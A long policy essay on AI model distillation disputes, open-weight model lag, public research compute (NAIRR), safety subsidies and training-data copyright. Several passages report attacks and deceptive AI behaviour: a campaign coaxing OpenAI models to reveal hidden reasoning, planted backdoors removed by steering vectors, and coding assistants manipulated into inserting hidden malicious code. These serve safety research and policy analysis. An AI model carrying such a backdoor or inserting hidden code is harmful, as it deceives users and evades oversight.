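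In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reported China's reply that its AI industry had progressed independently. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who said evidence was lacking, some of whom pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

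The dates also limit how much of Kimi K3 Kratsios's charge can explain. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, and Anthropic had switched Fable off for part of the time between. Moonshot could hardly have built a model with 2.8 trillion weights out of Fable's answers in less than six weeks. But it could have used them in the last stages of training, and MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that a developer can quickly start collecting answers from a new model.

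OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a campaign that began in the first week of July manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence that linked the campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

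By then American agencies had named six Chinese companies in an advisory. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published its article on the dispute (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted an expert who called Anthropic's complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

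The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. But that doesn't rebut the charge about fraudulent accounts, which is specific enough to seem fairly credible. The claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models has much less support. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry relies on distillation. Anthropic also uses the claim to argue for tighter chip export controls, which would hold back its competitors.

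### Terms of service in place of property rights

In February, Anthropic complained that the three developers had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. It did not allege copyright infringement, which would have been hard to support. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that AI companies probably have few intellectual property rights in what they sell. Courts may treat model weights as purely functional, in which case copyright would not protect them. The companies generally claim no ownership of their models' answers, and under current law they probably couldn't own them.

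Companies therefore rely on contracts, but these can be hard to enforce. Federal copyright law can override state-law claims that recreate its protections, so some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley think that laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks offer little extra help. They expect clauses against competition to be even harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses, because antitrust law and related doctrines may block them.

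Contracts also don't bind third parties who obtain the answers. If a customer posts Claude's answers online, a rival that never dealt with Anthropic can train on them. This gap matters in practice because companies find it harder to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations than to stop direct querying, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

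When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, so their conclusions were largely untested. Their argument is also more damaging to a company that releases weights under a restrictive licence than to one that keeps them, because a closed developer can suspend an account whether or not a court would enforce the contract. In February, Anthropic listed similarly practical measures: detecting suspicious traffic, checking identities, sharing information with other companies and making its outputs less useful for distillation.

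### What the restrictions cost researchers

A clause against building competing models can cover a lot of research. A university group might want to train a small model on Claude's answers to test whether an unwanted behavior passes from one model to the other. The group has no product to sell, but if it releases the small model, someone could use it in place of Claude. A cautious university lawyer may advise against the project, while a company that already uses fake accounts will ignore the clause. Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should not enforce many of these terms, partly because they discourage good-faith research.

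Technical defences can also affect researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these most often. It also looks for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, but researchers studying whether that reasoning is honest might do the same. Hiding the reasoning protects the developer from imitators but deprives outside researchers of some of the best evidence about deception. Developers can show it to selected evaluators, as OpenAI did with METR, but this helps only researchers with such an agreement.

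Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, rather than private contracts, to decide which uses of AI to forbid. A narrower contract clause would also help research. A company could ban selling models trained on its outputs but still permit experiments, publication and the release of small research models. Rivals could learn something from the published work, but probably much less than from 151 million answers.

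### A lead of a few months

Open-weight models limit a developer's exclusivity even if nobody distils its models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a public closed model at least matched an open model's score and the day the open model's weights were released. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

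How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on which ability researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists general and cybersecurity comparisons, and the UK's AI Security Institute made its own cybersecurity comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a larger gap on tests with unpublished questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to published questions.

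| Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Average for the best open models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

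AISI had measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up in the area where companies most want to restrict access. But all these figures would be larger if they included models that companies haven't released.

A lead like this is somewhat like a very short patent. While it lasts, customers who want the best model must buy from a closed developer. Once an open model catches up, anyone with enough chips can offer a similar service. A patent lasts nearly 80 times as long as Kimi's 93-day lag, but an AI company can renew its lead by releasing a better model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

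In the earlier example, a company with a monopoly throughout the model's life earns $2,025 million above serving costs. Suppose the model's life is one year, and after three months an open-weight rival forces the price down to the serving cost. The company then earns about $506 million, a third of what it spent on training. It would need almost nine months of exclusivity to break even.

Competition from open models is weaker than this in practice. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. Running open models also requires chips, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Free weights did not yet make service cheap or unlimited, and companies that own many chips keep an advantage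 even when their models are no longer better.

A short, renewable lead gives a company a reason to ship its next improvement before rivals match the last one, but much less reason to fund safety research that might take three years to produce anything useful.

### Does investment depend on exclusivity?

Short leads have not stopped frontier companies from investing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that the open model DeepSeek V3 had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a composite benchmark score by December 2024, yet developers of closed models went on to train much stronger ones. Anthropic has since made a deal with SpaceX for much more computing power. Their continued investment is evidence against the idea that developers need anything like 20 years of protection.

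Closed developers have earned their revenue and attracted investment while keeping their weights secret and usually leading open models by several months, so their record doesn't show how much they would invest with no protection at all. Investors may also be paying for a chance at much larger profits later, which they might expect to disappear if every developer had to publish its weights. Economists can compare patented genes with unpatented ones, but they have no similar group of frontier companies that has had to operate without exclusivity.

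Open-weight developers are the closest comparison. Moonshot keeps training large models and giving them away. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that this could make business sense because other organisations can run the model on their own computers, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's capacity would allow. Amazon has an additional reason to give models away, since it also sells computing power. But even Moonshot keeps some exclusivity. It sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing the weights.

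If the distillation charges are true, open developers also save money by using work that closed developers paid for, so their success doesn't show that frontier investment would survive if everyone released weights. Dean Ball, who by July was working for OpenAI, warned that a world dominated by open models could bring "full AI communism". More usefully, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that economics will matter more than ability in the long run. It predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive business tasks, while closed developers will perhaps pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

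A modest loss of exclusivity, such as giving vetted researchers deep access, would probably have little effect on investment, because it wouldn't give customers another supplier. Requiring developers to release weights on launch day would be a much bigger change, and present investment is no guide to its effects.

### Open weights as research material

Researchers who download a model can examine its activations, retrain it and remove its safeguards without asking anyone. They can also keep a copy so that another group can repeat the experiment years later, whereas a closed developer may have retired its model by then.

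Steering, for example, requires this access. It adds a chosen pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues tested it on a model with half a billion weights and a planted backdoor, so the model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the text. A steering vector almost eliminated the triggered behaviour. The researchers then trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. The translated vector reduced the trigger's success rate in these models from about 100 percent to below 5 percent.

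Open models are also useful for studying misuse. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers need to know this because they have less time to deliver a fix after publishing it.

The same openness helps attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. Even if Z.ai had trained it to refuse, users could have undone that training. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for every customer in June, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

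Findings from open models may also not apply to closed ones. A technique that removes a backdoor planted by researchers may not work on deception that a much stronger model learned during its own training. The gap of a few months between closed and open models matters most when a dangerous ability has just appeared, because open models may not have it yet.

### Small "analog" models

As a compromise, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that each frontier developer be required to release a small "analog" of its model, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights. The developer would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, distil the frontier model into it, and release it under a permissive licence one to three months after the large model. Outsiders could then study the analog closely while the developer kept its main product closed.

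An analog would be much weaker than the best open-weight models, which researchers already have, but it would have the advantage of being closely related to a particular closed model. If Claude flattered its users because of something in its training data, an analog trained on the same data might do so too, and researchers could look for the cause. They would learn little about that cause by studying an open-weight model such as Kimi.

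The evidence that findings transfer from small models to large ones is still limited. Upadhyay and colleagues rely on the backdoor experiment, whose lead author also co-wrote their paper, and on another study that moved steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. The larger model in these tests had at most eight times as many weights as the smaller one, while a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog.

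They also overstate the results of a 2023 OpenAI experiment in which a weak model supervised GPT-4. They write that GPT-4 recovered over 90 percent of its performance on standard benchmarks, but OpenAI says in its own summary only that it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

The proposal's cost estimate is also too low. It estimates that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, including 5,700 chip-hours to train it from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.3 million chip-hours to train Llama 3 8B, which is the same size, on about 15 trillion tokens. At the proposal's price of $12.29 per chip-hour, that would cost $16 million. Meta's figure is the better guide because the analog must use the frontier model's training data. For a model as large as Kimi K3, even the smallest permitted analog would have 14 billion weights and cost about $28 million. A frontier company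 could afford this, but it would be a noticeable expense.

Usefulness and safety also conflict. An analog that kept most of the large model's abilities could help criminals and compete with the original, but researchers couldn't use a weaker one to study behaviour that depends on the lost abilities, such as skilful deception. Upadhyay and colleagues claim both that distillation can preserve nearly all of a model's capability and that analogs would be too weak to replace the original. Both claims can be true for different tasks, but a regulator would need to know which abilities survive before requiring a release that nobody can undo.

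Researchers would still need the developer to try their methods on the frontier model. Analogs therefore look most promising for developing interpretability tools and tracing the effects of training data, and least promising for deciding whether a particular frontier model is safe. Before releasing any weights, a company could test the idea by training an analog, letting a few outside researchers study it on site, and publishing how often their findings held for the full model.

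## Public computing power for researchers: the US National AI Research Resource

A researcher who downloads Kimi K3 gets all 2.8 trillion weights but can't do much with them on a university computer. If each weight takes one byte, the model fills the memory of at least 35 H100s, Nvidia AI chips (GPUs) that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A 2024 survey found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget to rent more, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers free computing time on government and company machines.

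### Every hour has another use

Chip time, unlike model weights or data, is used up when someone uses it. Lending an idle machine takes some electricity and staff time, and Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, argues that institutions need something in return even for that. Lending a busy machine also means giving up the work it was doing.

Frontier developers' machines are usually in use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that serves customers, research and internal use. Anthropic also says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so any computing time it gives outsiders comes from its customers or its own projects.

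When chip time is free, a queue forms, and someone has to decide who gets served.

### From pilot to permanent programme

President Biden ordered the pilot in October 2023, and NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot continued. OpenMined's *Two Years In* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for expanding it. By early 2026 the pilot had 28 private contributors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

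Government Executive (2026) reported in September that NAIRR, originally due to expire in January 2026, was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. That money pays for coordination and support but not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million NSF programme, announced in August, will support state and regional computing hubs.

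NAIRR's total budget is hard to determine because much of what it offers is time on existing government machines or donated services. The Biden administration requested $30 million for the pilot's second year. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, NSF requested $655 million for all its AI work for 2026 and promised to continue the pilot, but didn't list a separate amount for it.

Calling NAIRR "permanent" may also be optimistic. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, but the administration requested only about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Its sponsors first introduced it in 2023, and by June 2026 the House version had passed only in committee. That version would rely on donations from agencies and companies instead of new federal money, according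 to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*.

Britain has committed more public money to computing hardware. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the government spent £250 million on the first stage of a similar programme and pledged more than £1 billion to make it twenty times as large by 2030.

### Who gets the chips

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules as of January. Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, on a project that involves AI. They submit up to three pages explaining what they want to do and how many chip-hours they need. At least two reviewers assess the proposal, and a committee then matches successful projects to machines. Applicants hear back within three months. Successful applicants must use their allocation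 within a year and make their results public.

Reviewers favour teams that are ready to start. This avoids wasting chip time, but it gives an advantage to teams that already have machines to test their methods on. NAIRR now offers small start-up allocations, with a decision in two weeks, which should help newcomers.

The matching committee is a bigger concern for safety researchers, because it includes a representative of every provider. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to have their applications hidden from the companies. A researcher who wants donated OpenAI credits to test whether OpenAI's models deceive people presumably can't ask for this, so OpenAI may learn about the study before it starts.

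Demand exceeded supply from the beginning. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, its director said that reviewers had rated 50 positively but there weren't enough resources for them all (FedScoop, *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*). By April 2025 NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*).

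An approval rate of nearly 60 percent is high for a research programme, but it understates the shortage of computing power because the committee can approve a project for less time than it requested, and researchers who need thousands of chips have little reason to apply. NAIRR had supported about 900 research teams and educators by mid-2026. That number is an imperfect measure of research because, as *After the Award* (2026) points out, a programme may count credits as access even when the recipient can't activate them.

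It is unclear how much of this went to safety research. The first call for proposals emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and the first projects included work on language model safety and deepfake detection. By January 2026, interpretability, security and trust were grouped with methods for scientific discovery in one of six focus areas. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts teams and students but not safety projects. Two of the five projects it highlights concern AI security or interpretability, but NSF picked them as showcases, so they are weak evidence of the overall share.

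### How far an award goes

In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's machines together had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s. At perfect efficiency they would have needed 64 days to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. Meta alone planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

The Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5 percent of the pilot's total but is no longer on the list as of January 2026. The newest chips on that list, H100s and similar models, number about 1,360. The computing power used for notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, or growing more than fivefold each year.

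Individual awards vary a lot. Nvidia's contribution gave each project at least four of its DGX computers for a month, according to AINAUTEN's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Each computer has eight chips, so four of them provide about 23,000 chip-hours in a month. Blockchain News describes a much larger project at the University of Michigan that used 200,000 hours on one supercomputer to build models for chemistry. The cloud company Voltage Park donated a million H100 hours to the whole programme.

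Few costs have been published for a typical interpretability study, so the table uses two illustrative ones. The comparison is approximate because the chips differ in speed.

| Use | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability study of a small model: 4 chips for two weeks | 1,300 |
| Interpretability study of a model as large as Kimi K3: 40 chips for two weeks | 13,400 |
| Nvidia's minimum award | 23,000 |
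| University of Michigan project | 200,000 |
| Voltage Park's entire donation | 1 million |
| Training Llama 3 8B | 1.3 million |
| Training GPT-4, at perfect efficiency | 7.7 million |

An award is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model but fairly large compared with the cost of a safety study. Training GPT-4 would take about 330 of Nvidia's minimum awards, while a single award could pay for a study of the largest open models. Many evaluations cost even less. Collecting 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from Claude Fable 5 would cost about $5,000, although tests in which a model works on its own for hours can cost far more.

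### Safety research with public chips

Public computing power is most useful to safety researchers when they can combine it with open weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University, uses NAIRR resources to let researchers examine and alter the internal computations of very large models. A shared service also conserves scarce chips, because researchers can take turns using one loaded copy of a model instead of each occupying dozens of chips.

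Researchers can also train models with deliberate faults, known as model organisms. A University of Washington project studied how a model's original training affects later attempts to remove a backdoor. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. Much of the work on model organisms and AI control doesn't need a frontier model, so public computing power suits these areas well, and both companies and conferences have neglected them.

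Computing power doesn't help researchers answer questions about a particular closed model, such as whether Claude's training rewarded deception or whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. Anthropic and OpenAI donate access to their models through NAIRR, but credits for an ordinary model service don't include weights, checkpoints or training records. The CREATE AI Act would add "structured access to AI models", which could help if that access covers more than inputs and outputs.

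Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) go further in *An Alternative to Regulation*, proposing that public bodies provide AI models themselves. Researchers could then study a large model without depending on a private developer for access to its internals. They acknowledge that a public model would risk irrelevance if it weren't competitive, though it could still serve as a platform for science. At NAIRR's present scale, only the scientific role is realistic. Training a model the size of Llama 3 8B would use more than Voltage Park's whole donation, and the model would still be far too weak for studying how the most capable systems behave.

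### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Giving AI developers cheaper chips won't necessarily make AI safer, because they can spend the savings on making models more powerful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The better a developer's performance relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win a prize. A disaster eliminates the prize and harms every developer.

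Developer performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*, where *X*ₚ is the computing power spent on performance, *B* is the developer's productivity and *β* measures how quickly performance grows with computing power. Safety is

*s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*)

where *X*ₛ is the computing power spent on safety, and *A* and *α* play the same roles as *B* and *β*. The last term makes a more powerful system harder to keep safe, and *θ* measures how much harder. The value *s* gives the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 percent chance.

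If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). The extra safety spending raises the odds, and the extra performance lowers them. Jensen and colleagues find that, if developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. The table shows the results for *α* = *β* = 0.5.

| *θ* | Odds of safety if all computing power doubles | Odds if only safety computing power doubles |
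| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Up 19% | Up 41% |
| 1 | No change | Up 41% |
| 1.5 | Down 16% | Up 41% |

Nobody knows the real value of *θ* for frontier AI, and it may change as models become more capable.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. Supporting a developer that is much more worried than its rivals about the difficulty of safety usually helps, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often increases the risk, since its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. A government that gives a modest discount to the company with the best safety reputation could therefore make a disaster more likely.

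Jensen and colleagues found these results by calculating the developers' best responses to each other for many combinations of parameter values, so they are patterns in the model rather than proofs. The model also covers only one round of competition, with no developers entering or leaving. The large-subsidy result fails if the favoured developer wants more powerful AI for its own sake, as several frontier companies seem to.

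### Paying only for safety work

The clear advantage of subsidies tied to safety in the last column of the table depends on the assumption that the recipient keeps its other spending the same. In Gan's reference case, a developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. If a government paid for the 5 percent, the developer could do the same safety research and move the chips it had been using for safety to capability research. The subsidy would then work like a general one.

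A government could avoid this by requiring the company to increase its total safety work, but then it would have to check how the company uses its chips. Gan notes that safety research is difficult to tell from capability research, and some safety research improves capability too. Jensen and colleagues mention offering computing discounts in return for a safety commitment, but leave the idea for future work.

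Universities and nonprofits are easier to subsidise than AI developers, because most have no frontier model to divert the chips to and few could afford the safety research otherwise. Some funders, such as the Alignment Project, already attach computing grants to safety funding. NAIRR is closer to a general subsidy, since it also supports work on farming, medicine and faster automation. But most of its recipients aren't competing to build frontier models, so the result about cheaper chips for rival developers doesn't apply to it directly.

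NAIRR could still speed up capability research indirectly. Its users must publish, and a more efficient training method found on a few dozen chips could help a company that has hundreds of thousands. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics on tight budgets have often developed ideas that later scale. The usual objection, that NAIRR is too small to matter at the frontier, is probably right about training large models, since companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024. It is less convincing about ideas, which can take little computing power to discover.

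Dependence on companies is a more immediate problem. By April 2025, government resources had supported 266 projects and company resources 172, with some projects using both. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". A researcher can't plan a three-year study around donated computing that may stop, and the House bill would make NAIRR rely more on donations.

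NSF answers, in Antypas's account of the first year, that the partnership offers a much richer range of resources than government could alone. This is a good defence of donated access to Claude or GPT models, which no public machine can replace, but a weaker defence of donated chips, which the government can buy.

The small scale would also matter less if NSF reserved some of the chips for safety research, as its first call for proposals came close to doing. A tenth of the 1,360 newest chips, running all year, would provide about 1.2 million chip-hours, enough for almost 90 studies of a model as large as Kimi K3. However, NAIRR shares these machines with other programmes and couldn't count on having all of them.

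## Training data and user records held by AI companies

A university team with publicly provided chips and a downloaded model still usually lacks the model's training text and knows little about how people use the model, because AI companies keep most of this data to themselves. The companies copied much of the text from authors and publishers without permission, and they argue in court that they didn't need it. They therefore want access to other people's works and exclusive control of their own records, which puts them on both sides of the access-incentive tradeoff.

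### Copyright in training data

US law allows some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training, but for different reasons. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train Claude on copyrighted books, but had no right to the millions of copies it downloaded from pirate sites. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had also used pirated books, because the plaintiffs presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that such copying would often be illegal. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, point out that the facts were very similar, so case-by-case rulings give developers and authors little guidance in advance.

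Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the piracy. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. Authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The settlement resolves claims about past copying and doesn't give Anthropic a licence for future training.

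The Third Circuit, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, sided with the copyright owner on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that built a search engine for court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service attach to each case.

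In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the court held that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were original enough to protect and that ROSS had used them to build a direct competitor. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", even though ROSS's product never showed users a headnote, only passages from court opinions that anyone may copy. ROSS had closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

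Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. The judges stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states its view in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

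The ruling seems most threatening to a company whose product replaces the works it was trained on, as when people use a chatbot instead of a newspaper. Distillation resembles what ROSS did, but the ruling probably won't help Anthropic, because it is unlikely to own a copyright in Claude's answers.

The largest pending case combines about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counted 56 briefs from outsiders. Publishers, the actors' union and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the plaintiffs, while library associations and Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Rights holders filed eight more AI copyright suits in November, according to Harfield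 (2026) in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

### Who could afford a licence?

If the plaintiffs win, developers will have to buy licences or do without the works. Licences would pay authors, but they could also protect the largest AI companies from new competitors.

At $3,000 each, 482,000 books cost about $1.45 billion, nearly as much as the whole training bill in the earlier example. A piracy settlement is a poor guide to market prices, but $3,000 isn't absurd, since in 2024 HarperCollins offered an AI company three-year licenses to some of its nonfiction titles for $5,000 each. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can instead buy one copy of each book and scan it. At an assumed $20 per copy, including scanning, all 482,000 would cost less than $10 million.

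A fixed licence fee puts small newcomers at a disadvantage. A fee of $500 million comes to about $11 for each of the monopolist's 45 million users. A newcomer with a million users would have to recover $500 from each, but nobody in the example will pay more than $100. A royalty set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem.

Exclusive licences are worse for newcomers than ordinary ones. Suppose a news archive is worth $20 million to each of three developers if they all have it, but $80 million to a developer that has it alone and can win customers from the others. The publisher could earn up to $60 million from three ordinary licences or up to $80 million from one exclusive licence. It will choose the exclusive licence, which may benefit its authors, but the other two developers can't use the archive at any price.

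Academics have less money than start-ups but sometimes more legal protection. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and publishers can't remove this right by contract. In the United States a university must rely on fair use. It would have a better case than ROSS because it isn't building a commercial substitute, but it would still have to pay lawyers to argue it.

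Some researchers avoid copyright questions by using only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. In 2025 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and its collaborators released eight terabytes of such text, called the Common Pile. The 7-billion-weight models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of that size. That performance is enough for many experiments, but those Llama models were already at least two years old.

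### An intermediary between authors and AI companies

Dai and colleagues argue that both free use and strict copyright fail authors. They model each author's work as an imperfect answer to a question. Effort makes the answer more accurate, but authors share conventions and biases, so an AI model learns less from two conventional authors than from two original ones. In the model, a single AI company offers each author a price per unit of effort, and the authors then decide how much effort to put in.

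Suppose a fully original author's effort is worth $80 per unit to the company, and *h* units cost the author $2*h*² in total, so each extra unit costs more than the last. At a price of $*p* per unit, the author works until another unit would cost as much as it pays, which happens at *h* = *p*/4. Their combined gain is largest at 20 units, but to get that many the company has to pay $80 for every unit and keeps nothing. The company's own gain is 80*h* − 4*h*², which is largest when it offers $40 per unit and gets 10 units.

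| Arrangement | Units of effort | Company pays | Author's gain | Company's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free use | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Company offers $40 per unit | 10 | $400 | $200 | $400 |
| $80 per unit | 20 | $1,600 | $800 | $0 |
| $80 per unit, less a fixed $500 | 20 | $1,100 | $300 | $500 |

The last row shows the proposed remedy, in which an intermediary bargains with the company for all the authors and sets a two-part price. The per-unit payment makes 20 units worthwhile for the author, and the fixed part divides the gains. In this example, the two sides split evenly the $200 they gain over the ordinary market.

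In the ordinary market, an original author does half the efficient amount of work, while a conventional author in a large market of similar authors does 79 percent. For the conventional author, the value of extra effort falls with the square of the effort already made, so the efficient amount is low to begin with. The company still acts as if effort cost twice as much, but this reduces effort only by a factor of the cube root of 2. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty", meaning that original authors fall further short of the efficient amount, not that they get a lower price per unit. The intermediary would divide the authors' share of the gains according to how much each adds to the value of the collection.

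In a long-run version of the model, authors rely more on AI as it improves, and their work becomes more alike. The price the company pays them falls, and original authors may leave. If they do, the AI model's accuracy reaches a ceiling no matter how much conventional text the company buys. This result depends on the company paying every author the same price. If it could recognise original work and pay more for it, the original authors would stay.

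The case against free use is weaker than the zeros in the table imply. The model leaves out readers, so its authors earn money only from AI companies. Real authors also sell books and subscriptions, so the strength of the case depends on how many of those sales AI takes away. Dai and colleagues cite a significant decline in traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared.

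The single buyer is also a strong assumption. Several AI companies can use the same book, so an author who turns down a low offer from one could still sell to the others. The scheme requires an intermediary that knows how original each author is and what each could earn elsewhere, and a way to measure effort, or at least quality. Dai and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the scheme as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

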